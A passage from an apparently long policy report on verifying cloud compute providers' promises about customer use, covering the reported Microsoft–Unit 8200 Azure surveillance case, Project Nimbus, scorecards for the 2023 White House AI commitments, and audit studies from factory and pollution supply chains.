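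Much of this work concerns inference, but a provider's hardest cases may involve training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that proving every step of training or inference takes a lot of computation, and suggests committing to the numbers that chips exchange over the network as they work. According to the paper, no published design is known to do this. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, by David (in Somerville) (2026), concludes that the technical tools for verifying an agreement between countries aren't ready for use. David acknowledges not being an expert, but the conclusion agrees with that of Baker and colleagues a year earlier.

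The simpler measurements are closer to practical use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power and its split between training and inference among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. A buyer could therefore ask a provider for a metered ledger today, and for committed records of rented jobs when the technology matures.

### A listed customer with a false purpose

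Suppose one of the four rule-breakers is a real company with a known owner. It wants to find new poisons, but it tells the provider that it is training a model to predict which chemicals are poisonous so that drug makers can avoid them.

An auditor may find that a customer's file is complete, that the chip-hours in the ledger are correct and match the meter, and that the customer really is training a model. The hashes match because nobody has changed the records. Even an inspector who could read the code and data might learn little about the model's intended use, since the same model can rank chemicals from safest to most poisonous or the reverse.

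The provider can ask the customer for evidence of its declared purpose, such as contracts with drug makers, and an employee of the customer may come forward. Both are ordinary investigative methods that depend on what people are willing to reveal.

The wording of the rule determines how much of this problem remains. Records can show whether a customer broke a rule against training above a certain number of operations, but a rule against developing poisons requires the provider to judge what the customer intends to do with the finished model, perhaps after the rental ends. Baker and colleagues make the related point that governments able to verify a technical limit still need a separate analysis to decide whether it addresses the danger. If a buyer replaced "no customer may develop poisons" with "no customer may use more than 1,000 chips without an outside review", an auditor could check the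 new rule against the ledger, but the company with 290 chips would comply even if it were developing poisons.

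## Reported breaches and public scorecards

In one of the best-documented cases of a cloud customer allegedly breaking its provider's rules, the customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, and the provider was Microsoft. Journalists learned of the alleged breach from leaked documents and sources. No audit or monitoring tool helped uncover it, though Microsoft later found some supporting evidence in its own records.

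### Microsoft's rules and its first review

Microsoft's acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct apply to all its customers, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. According to Microsoft (2025), both documents forbid using its cloud and AI services in ways that harm people or organisations, or that affect people in ways the law prohibits. Microsoft's standard terms also prohibit storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

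These rules bind the customer, but Microsoft has also promised not to provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. A customer who used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, for such surveillance would break the terms, and Microsoft would arguably fall short of its own promise, even if it didn't know about the surveillance.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had increased nearly 200 times after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gizmodo puts Microsoft's contract with Israel's defense ministry at $133 million. After employees and members of the public raised concerns, Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. On 15 May Microsoft announced that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found no evidence that anyone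 had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms.

Microsoft said it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on clouds run by other providers. Neither limit concerned Azure, so a reader could reasonably have taken the result to mean that there were no problems anywhere on Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft did not explain until September that it also doesn't open customers' content on Azure in this type of investigation.

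No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees that campaigns against the contracts, called the statement contradictory. According to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*, its member Hossam Nasr objected that Microsoft denied any harm while admitting it lacked insight into how customers used its technology. Microsoft had claimed only to have found no evidence, which is weaker than a denial. But readers couldn't judge how hard the reviewers had looked, because Microsoft did not name the outside firm and, according to Fortune, didn't answer a question about whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military during the review.

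### The Guardian's report

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The journalists used leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area within Azure. By early 2022 engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 were in daily contact.

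The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. The sources said the unit began storing the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure. Three intelligence sources said the recordings had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

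The claims about what Microsoft stored are better supported than the claims about what Unit 8200 did with the recordings, which rest on unnamed sources. Leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine equates the 11,500 terabytes to roughly 200 million hours of audio, but adds that nobody can tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The conversion implies an audio bitrate of 128 kilobits per second, twice the rate of a standard digital phone line, so the number of hours is only an illustration.

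Later accounts dropped these qualifications. Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026) presents the 200 million hours of intercepted calls as fact. It also reports that Microsoft's leadership concluded that the unit had violated the terms of service, which goes further than Microsoft's public statements on the case.

Microsoft told the journalists that it had worked with Unit 8200 on cybersecurity and had never known of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls through its services. It also said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military said that legally supervised agreements govern its work with companies and that it follows international law.

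After publication, the military added that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the ministry with Azure cloud services. The military may have meant that Microsoft sold it storage without helping to run the project, but the journalists' sources describe a dedicated team of Microsoft engineers.

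### The second review and the disabled services

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The two reviews differed more in what prompted them than in the kind of evidence they used.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted by | concerns from employees and the public about media reports | the Guardian's "additional and precise allegations" |
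| Reviewers | Microsoft and an unnamed outside firm | Covington & Burling, with an outside technical consultant |
| Evidence | interviews with dozens of employees; documents | financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
| Customer's content | not mentioned in the announcement | not read |
| Result | no evidence of harm or of a breach of terms | evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report |

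Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, reported the first results to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's article. He wrote that the evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some subscriptions for a unit within the ministry, including specific storage and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its reports drew partly on outside sources "that had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

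Smith did not say that the unit had broken the terms of service. Without reading the stored files, Microsoft could confirm that the ministry had used a lot of storage in the right country, but not that the files were recordings of civilians. It cut off the services on circumstantial evidence and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer.

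By then much of the data may have been gone. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's account that the unit hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data center after publication. Sources thought the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. Israeli military officials later told The Times of Israel that the unit had backed up its data before losing access, according to ComplexDiscovery. The unit therefore kept the recordings, even if Microsoft's decision ended this use of Azure.

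SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid called Microsoft's decision significant and unprecedented, but complained that the company had disabled only a small subset of services for one unit. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) published a letter in which it, Amnesty International and other groups urged Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

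### What has happened since

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was leaving. Its blog post described him as "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth, according to The National (2026). But *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that a Microsoft investigation team had visited Israel a few weeks earlier and summoned Haimovich. The team was examining a claim that the subsidiary's management had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left.

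Globes relies on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment. The group No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to hide its actions. According to Tech Times, Ireland's data protection regulator has received a formal complaint about the storage of the recordings.

Microsoft closed the matter in June with a final report. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the September findings and lists five follow-up steps:

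- stricter reviews before it signs contracts for national security work;
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries;
- periodic reviews of its policies when a project changes or a conflict breaks out;
- more guidance for employees on what its policies allow;
- a new channel, open to anonymous reports, for concerns about how customers use its technology.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that the summary leaves out the departures in Israel. The steps could help Microsoft learn more from customers before signing a contract and from its own staff afterwards, but none of them lets outsiders check whether Microsoft acts on what it learns.

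The wider relationship continues, and an Israeli budget report revealed a contract for software licences worth about $125 million that runs until 2027, according to Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper relaying Middle East Eye. Outsiders can also learn about a provider's government customers from public budgets, but this report doesn't show which software the ministry bought or which units use it.

### Project Nimbus and Amazon's facial recognition service

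In 2021 Google and Amazon won an Israeli government cloud contract called Project Nimbus. It is worth $1.2 billion, according to *অ্যামাজন থেকে মাইক্রোসফট, ফিলিস্তিনি নিধনে ইসরায়েলের সঙ্গে কীভাবে জড়িয়ে পড়ছে মার্কিন প্রযুক্তিপ্রতিষ্ঠান*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo that relays Al Jazeera. GreatReporter's *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026) reports that documents about the contract describe terms meant to stop the two companies from withdrawing their services even if Israel's use breached their ordinary rules. GreatReporter is a small, partisan outlet that relays other organisations' investigations, so its claims need more caution than those in the Microsoft case. Globes, whose sympathies are quite different, reports more tentatively that the companies are believed to have accepted protections that make it hard for them to cancel.

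If these accounts are right, a private contract prevents Google and Amazon from suspending at least one large customer for breaking their acceptable use policies, although a buyer who read those policies would expect them to be able to suspend any customer who did. Globes also reports that Google and Amazon accepted wider use of their technology by security forces than Microsoft did, so the same activity could break Microsoft's rules but comply with the terms Google or Amazon had agreed to.

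The second allegation concerns Amazon alone. According to the documents GreatReporter describes, an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's servers in early 2024 to analyse them with Rekognition, an Amazon tool that can recognise faces. The department, which manages extensive databases on Palestinians living under occupation, told Amazon about the upload beforehand. Jalal Abukhater of 7amleh, a digital rights organisation, told Al Jazeera that 3.5 million photographs were nothing compared with the number cameras constantly take of Palestinians.

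The upload may not have been a breach. Rekognition is designed to recognise faces, and Amazon's policy forbids illegal uses but not military ones. The upload broke the policy if the surveillance it served was illegal, and critics and the Israeli government disagree about whether it was.

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Project Nimbus | Amazon and the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | no technology for mass surveillance of civilians | ordinary terms of service | acceptable use policy |
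| Who reportedly knew | the unit; staff of the Israeli subsidiary, according to one source | Google, Amazon and the Israeli government | the department and Amazon |
| How it came out | leaked documents and 11 sources, through journalists | documents, through journalists | documents, through journalists |
| Delay | about three years, from 2022 to August 2025 | up to five years after the 2021 award | more than two years, from early 2024 to November 2026 |
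| Provider's answer | denied knowing, then disabled some services | unclear | unclear |

Journalists succeeded in these cases partly because they could combine sources from the provider and its customer. In the Microsoft case, intelligence officers could explain the purpose of the recordings, and Microsoft's documents showed how much data was stored and where. An auditor working for the provider would normally see only the provider's evidence.

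A buyer can't rely on this method, however, because nobody can commission a leak. Sources may also exaggerate or have a grievance, and outsiders often can't question them. The second review is valuable because it gave partial confirmation from a company that had strong reasons to prefer a different result.

### Why reported cases can't give a breach rate

A buyer might be tempted to compare providers by counting the reported cases against each. The count depends on two unknown quantities:

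Reported breaches = actual breaches × share that becomes public

Suppose one provider has four breaches and half of them become public, while another has 40 and only 5% become public. Both would have two reported breaches, although the second had ten times as many. To calculate a breach rate, the buyer would also need to know how many customers each provider has.

The share of violations that becomes public probably varies a great deal from case to case. Unit 8200 is famous, journalists around the world were covering the war it was involved in, and Microsoft employees were protesting against the contract. The four violators at the invented provider may be small companies that no reporter has heard of. If each of their violations had a 5% chance of becoming public, all four would stay hidden 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A buyer who initially thought the provider was equally likely to have four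 violators or none should still put the chance of four at 45% after finding no bad press.

Counting reported incidents can also penalise the more careful provider. Microsoft investigated, published results and disabled services, and each step produced more coverage. A provider that ignored a similar allegation would generate fewer headlines. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. It has two entries for the Microsoft affair, OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), from August 2025, and OECD's *Microsoft Fires Israel Head Over AI-Enabled Surveillance and Military Targeting in Gaza* (2026), from May 2026. A count of entries would therefore record the same affair as two incidents.

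The later entry also states that Microsoft dismissed Haimovich, which Microsoft has not confirmed. Its summary is labeled "AI generated", and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view. Such a database is useful for finding cases to investigate, but it can't show how common breaches are or whether a reported breach happened.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

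A scorecard avoids some of these problems because it rates every company on the same questions, whether or not anyone has accused that company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company got one point for each indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

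Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to check for anything they had missed. Two of them then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 52.3%. The table shows the three hyperscalers and Nvidia, which also rents out computing power. The last column is derived from the paper's averages and individual scores.

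| Company | Overall score | Points out of 30 | Points for protecting weights, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 83.3% | 25 | 2 |
| Google | 80.0% | 24 | 1 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 20 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 15 | 0 |
| Average of all 16 | 52.3% | 15.7 | 0.5 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for the highest score, and Apple had the lowest, 13.3%. CoreWeave and Nebius have no scores because they never signed the commitments.

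Small differences in the table mean little. Microsoft and Google are only one indicator apart, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about one indicator in four. The paper also gives an average of 74.4% for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes all three hyperscalers, but the scores it lists for them average 77.2%, a difference of about five points out of the 180 available to the six companies. The gap of four or five points between Amazon and the other two is more likely to be real, but this error could account for part of it.

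Wang and colleagues found the most widespread failure in weight protection, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies got no points. They acknowledge that a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so they think the others could reveal more without helping attackers.

Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. Many got these points automatically because they didn't make models that produce images or sound. A scorecard for cloud providers would need to avoid this, or a neocloud that builds no models could get points for commitments that don't apply to it.

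### Disclosure is not compliance

Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had published, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They argued that this was fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. As a result, the score measures how well a company documents its compliance, which can differ a lot from how well it complies.

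| | Silent company | Vocal company |
|---|---|---|
| Promises kept, out of 30 | 27 | 15 |
| Kept promises with convincing public documents | 9 | 15 |
| Broken promises with convincing public documents | 0 | 9 |
| Score | 30% | 80% |

The silent company keeps almost twice as many promises but scores less than half as much. The researchers did reject some claims for lack of detail. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Rejecting such claims makes it harder to score points with vague statements, but a detailed false statement would still earn a point.

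Wang and colleagues did not deduct points when a company's conduct conflicted with a commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety groups, although the end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step because the commitments were too vague for them to judge how much was enough.

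None of the 30 indicators covers what a company's cloud customers do, so Unit 8200's reported storage of calls on Azure could not have affected Microsoft's score of 83.3%. The scores cover information published by 31 December 2024, and by then the unit had reportedly been storing calls there for about two years. Even a Guardian article published before that date would not have changed the score, because the method excludes press reports.

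For its 2024 scorecard, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Its findings largely agree with those of Wang and colleagues. Asking companies directly can reveal information they haven't published, but they still decide what to disclose.

The scores are almost two years old, so they are a poor guide to current practice. They are more useful for deciding which documents to request. A buyer who stores model weights with Amazon could ask why the company scored only one of the three points for protecting weights, and whether an auditor has since examined the other two. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require this kind of information, for instance by having each company report six months after signing what it has done about each promise.

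### Why nobody noticed sooner

Data storage is hard to detect from outside. Neighbours noticed xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, but 11,500 terabytes would fit on about 1,700 hard drives, assuming 20 terabytes per drive and three copies of everything. At ten watts each, the drives would draw about 17 kilowatts, a small fraction of the half megawatt that each of the hypothetical rule-breakers uses. No satellite image or power meter at a large site would reveal the drives.

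Microsoft could not see what the files were because it had committed not to read customers' content. Its own records did show how much storage the ministry used and where, and it found this evidence within 50 days of the Guardian's article. The first review had also examined company documents but found nothing wrong. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which customer, country and kind of data to look for. A provider that routinely asked its largest storage customers to explain unusual growth might learn where to look without a press report.

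Some of the Microsoft employees best placed to notice the reported breach had reasons to keep quiet. One of +972 Magazine's intelligence sources said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that Unit 8200 had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Another source said some of the Microsoft engineers on the project had served in the unit. Employees with security clearances may also be unsure what they can legally tell headquarters, which would explain why Microsoft is reviewing how it manages clearances.

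In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to the leaked documents, and the unit's leaders hoped to store ten times as much data. A salesperson who asked awkward questions would have put that income at risk.

Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google and Amazon couldn't withdraw their services over a violation, so they would have had less reason to look for one. The documents indicate that Amazon already knew about the upload of the photographs, but the public didn't learn of it for more than two years, because providers usually have no duty to tell anyone else what a customer is doing.

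## Experiments and field studies from other supply chains

Press reports can't show how often a check fails, because nobody knows how many breaches stayed hidden. In other industries, researchers have sometimes solved this problem by measuring compliance independently. In India, for example, engineers retested factories' smoke and wastewater soon after auditors had tested them, and researchers compared the two sets of readings. Hardly anyone has done anything similar for cloud providers' commitments, so studies of factories and farms are the best available guide to how well an audit of a provider would work.

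### A supplier that can hide violations

Audits may change a supplier's behavior for better or worse. Plambeck and Taylor, in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, model a buyer and a supplier whose factory might harm workers or the environment. The buyer chooses how much effort to put into auditing. The supplier chooses how much care to take to prevent harm and how much effort to put into hiding problems from the auditor. A supplier that fails the audit loses the buyer's business.

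The chance of failing is the product of three numbers:

Chance of failing = a × (1 − h) × (1 − c)

Here a is the chance that the audit finds a violation that nobody has hidden, h is the chance that hiding a violation works, and c is the chance that the supplier's care prevents a violation.

*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, published in 2016, concludes that more auditing makes a supplier less careful if the supplier is likely to hide information from the auditor successfully. More auditing gives the supplier a reason to be more careful, but also a reason to hide more. When hiding usually succeeds, a violation rarely leads to a failed audit, so the supplier gains little by preventing one. The point at which more auditing starts to reduce care depends on how quickly hiding becomes more expensive. If the cost of hiding rises with the square of the probability that it succeeds, that point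 is a 50% probability of success.

The invented provider can illustrate this. Suppose the buyer's business is worth 1 to the provider, and that care costs it 0.6c² and hiding costs it 0.4h². The provider then chooses c and h to maximise

1 − a(1 − h)(1 − c) − 0.6c² − 0.4h²

The table shows its best choices at three levels of auditing.

| Audit effort (a) | Hiding succeeds (h) | Provider keeps its promise (c) | Audit catches a violation that exists | Provider fails the audit |
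|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 17% | 21% | 17% |
| 50% | 49% | 21% | 25% | 20% |
| 70% | 74% | 15% | 18% | 15% |

Raising the audit effort from 30% to 50% helps a little. Raising it to 70% makes the provider hide violations so much more that it keeps its promise less often and the audit catches fewer of its violations. The buyer might think the stricter audits are working, because the provider fails fewer of them.

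Under the same condition, publicising bad audit reports or lending the supplier money also makes the supplier hide more and take less care. Paying the supplier less makes it more careful, because a supplier with less to lose from a failed audit has less reason to hide. Penalties can backfire too. In one of Plambeck and Taylor's numerical examples, a penalty for causing harm reduces the buyer's own loss, so the buyer audits less, and the chance that the supplier prevents harm falls from 36% to 28%.

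The evidence that real suppliers are in this position is anecdotal. A Newswise item on the research gives two of Taylor's examples: software that produces two sets of reports, and hidden pipes for wastewater. A provider could similarly leave customers off its list or show an auditor only its best-run building. The model also applies to suppliers that secretly subcontract work, which resembles a provider renting chips to an undisclosed reseller.

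The model suggests that buyers of cloud computing can also audit too much, but it can't be used to determine how much is too much. Nobody has measured how easily cloud providers can hide violations, so a buyer can't tell which row of the table describes its provider. The buyer can still choose checks that make violations hard to hide, such as comparing the customer list with bank receipts. In the example, when audit effort is 70%, doubling the cost of hiding raises the chance that the provider keeps its promise from 15% to 44%, provided the buyer doesn't respond by auditing less.

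### Moving business to where auditors look less

An organisation can also respond to audits by changing how it does business. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz studied this among public bodies in Chile, which could buy goods through an auction or directly from a supplier. Auctions are meant to be more competitive, but they have more rules to follow, so auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract and found more than twice as many infractions.

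After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, and small, local and existing suppliers became more likely to win contracts. Officials regarded the consequences of an infraction as severe, which would explain why they avoided auctions, the procedure with more checks.

This result is stronger evidence than a model because it comes from real purchases, although government offices differ from companies in many ways. If cloud auditors check 30 points in every direct customer's file but only two in a reseller's, a provider can reduce its recorded problems by selling more through resellers. The buyer would then see a cleaner report but know less about who uses the chips. To notice this, the buyer would need to see how the provider's business is divided between direct customers and resellers, as well as the number of exceptions.

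### Buyers who share audits

Two buyers who use the same supplier can save money by auditing it together, and the supplier has more to lose if both would leave. Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty*, compare three arrangements:

- **Independent audits.** Each buyer audits the supplier and acts only on its own findings.
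- **Shared audits.** Each buyer carries out its own audit but shares the report. If the supplier fails either audit, both buyers reject its product.
- **A joint audit.** The buyers split the cost of one audit, and both reject the product if the supplier fails.

In the paper's model, joint audits always produce more compliance than the other two arrangements. The result for shared audits depends on costs. The table applies the paper's formulas to prices from its examples, where the supplier earns 900 from each buyer. "Compliance" means the chance that the supplier complies.

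| Arrangement | Compliance if complying fully costs 800 and a perfect audit costs 100 | Compliance if complying fully costs 1,500 and a perfect audit costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54% | 93% |
| Shared | 65% | 91% |
| Joint | 70% | 96% |

In the last column, sharing reports makes compliance slightly worse because each buyer relies on the other to audit. The chance that a buyer's own audit would find a violation drops from 73% to 47%. With a supplier whose compliance costs are this high, the problem arises only when a perfect audit costs less than about 18. Auditing a large cloud provider is expensive, so a small loss from sharing is probably not the main concern.

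The joint arrangement reduces the supplier's profit. If a violation would cost each buyer more than full compliance costs the supplier, the buyers gain more than the supplier loses and can compensate it. Large buyers of computing power could therefore offer a provider a slightly higher price for accepting a joint audit.

After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,100 workers, European clothing retailers set up the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and North American retailers set up a similar alliance. Caro and colleagues see both as examples of common standards with a collective penalty, but their results come from a model, not from data on the factories.

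Three of the model's assumptions fit cloud computing poorly. The model assumes that the two buyers know about each other, but a buyer of computing power usually doesn't know who else rents from its provider. It also assumes that the supplier loses more than its profit on the contract when a buyer leaves. A cloud provider with a waiting list for its chips might replace the buyer within days, and a buyer with a ten-year contract may be unable to leave at all. Buyers who compete with one another would also need antitrust advice before agreeing on a collective penalty.

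The third assumption is that the supplier can't hide anything. If it can, a collective penalty has the same effect in Plambeck and Taylor's model as more auditing, because it raises the expected cost of a detected violation. A provider that successfully hides violations more than half the time might respond to a joint audit by hiding more. A joint audit is therefore most promising for checks that are hard to evade.

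A buyer's reluctance to find violations can also weaken audits. Zhang, Aydin and Parker (2019), in *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks*, note that when a supplier fails an audit, the buyer has to pay to fix the problem or drop the supplier, and both are costly. An AI developer that depends on one provider for most of its chips could have to suspend its own service if it dropped that provider, so it may prefer not to audit the provider closely.

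### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit since 1996. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm can't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate of an auditor who files false reports.

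Few people trusted the audit results. Plants in the study reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system with the regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

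1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
4. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

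Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some control plants without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare what auditors wrote with a second measurement of the same pollutant at the same spot.

### How often the auditors reported falsely

At the control plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who makes up a reading has reason to choose one in this range, because it passes without looking implausibly low.

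Across all the pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

The reform didn't end the problem. At the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Plants also knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their equipment more cleanly on those days. Even when the auditor is honest, an audit report is only a snapshot of a supplier's practices, as Kraft, Valdés and Zheng describe it in *Motivating Supplier Social Responsibility under Incomplete Visibility*.

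Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the difference came from a few extremely dirty control plants, and giving the highest readings less weight lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

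The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. They probably cleaned up because an honest report of their pollution was likely to bring a penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of the cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those where it was under one and a half times the limit.

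### Would the same reform work for cloud audits?

An auditor hired by a cloud provider has the same reason to please the client as one hired by a textile plant, and much more money is involved. Of the findings from other industries, this one applies best to cloud compute. It also shows that rotating auditors and threatening to disqualify them, as Gujarat already did, may achieve little if the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

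The researchers introduced most of the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and reported pollution at the reformed plants then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the random assignment. A buyer who copies only one part of the reform, such as paying into a central fund, shouldn't expect the full result. A provider that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if the fund paid the fee.

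Back-checks would be easy to add to an audit of customer files. A second auditor would reread a random fifth of the files without the first auditor knowing which ones. Back-checks are more likely to catch a dishonest auditor when errors are common. In Gujarat, more than a quarter of the readings were false, so a small sample was enough. If an auditor read all 400 of the invented provider's customer files and passed four bad ones, a second auditor who reread 80 files would have a 59% chance of picking at least one of the four. If the first auditor passed only one bad file, the chance of picking it would be 20%.

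Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Far fewer firms could audit the records of a large AI data center, and some of them may already do other work for the provider. Duflo and colleagues note that when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books, it may be better to assign the auditor for more than a year.

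The effect on pollution would be harder to reproduce among cloud providers than the effect on reporting. Gujarat's regulator could shut plants down, and the plants that improved were the ones most likely to face closure. Nobody has comparable power to enforce a voluntary promise about cloud customers. More honest audits would show buyers which providers break their promises, but those providers would have a reason to improve only if buyers moved their business or enforced a contract.

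Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 through lower pollution, but they stress that these numbers are far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### Which auditors record more violations

Two auditors can visit the same factory and write different reports, even when nobody is paying for a good result. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company conducted all of them between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed codes of conduct on issues such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The auditors used a common checklist and recorded whether they found a violation for each item.

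The researchers compared repeated audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories couldn't explain the results. They also adjusted for other factors, such as the number of auditors and whether the factory knew about the audit in advance.

| Audit team | Violations recorded | Likely relevance to a cloud audit |
|---|---|---|
| Includes someone who has audited the factory before | fewer | high; familiarity can make any auditor less alert |
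| Has more experience or more training in audit skills | more | high; customer records and chip logs are harder to read than a fire exit |
| Works for a fee that the factory or its agent pays | fewer | high; this agrees with the evidence from Gujarat |
| Consists only of men | fewer | uncertain |

The last finding may depend on conditions in factories. Auditors interviewed for the study said that most workers in the factories they visited were women, who talked more openly to female auditors. An auditor who reads customer files at a cloud provider relies less on such conversations, though interviews with staff still matter.

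Each additional year of experience brings a smaller benefit. For teams with no member over about 30, the estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company recorded roughly 15% to 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year.

Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this study had no second measurement. Short and colleagues counted the violations auditors recorded, so they couldn't tell whether a longer list was more accurate. New auditors might sometimes record trivial problems that a returning auditor would sensibly ignore. Nobody assigned auditors or payers at random either. The finding about payment is more convincing because it agrees with the Gujarat results, but the finding about returning auditors needs more caution.

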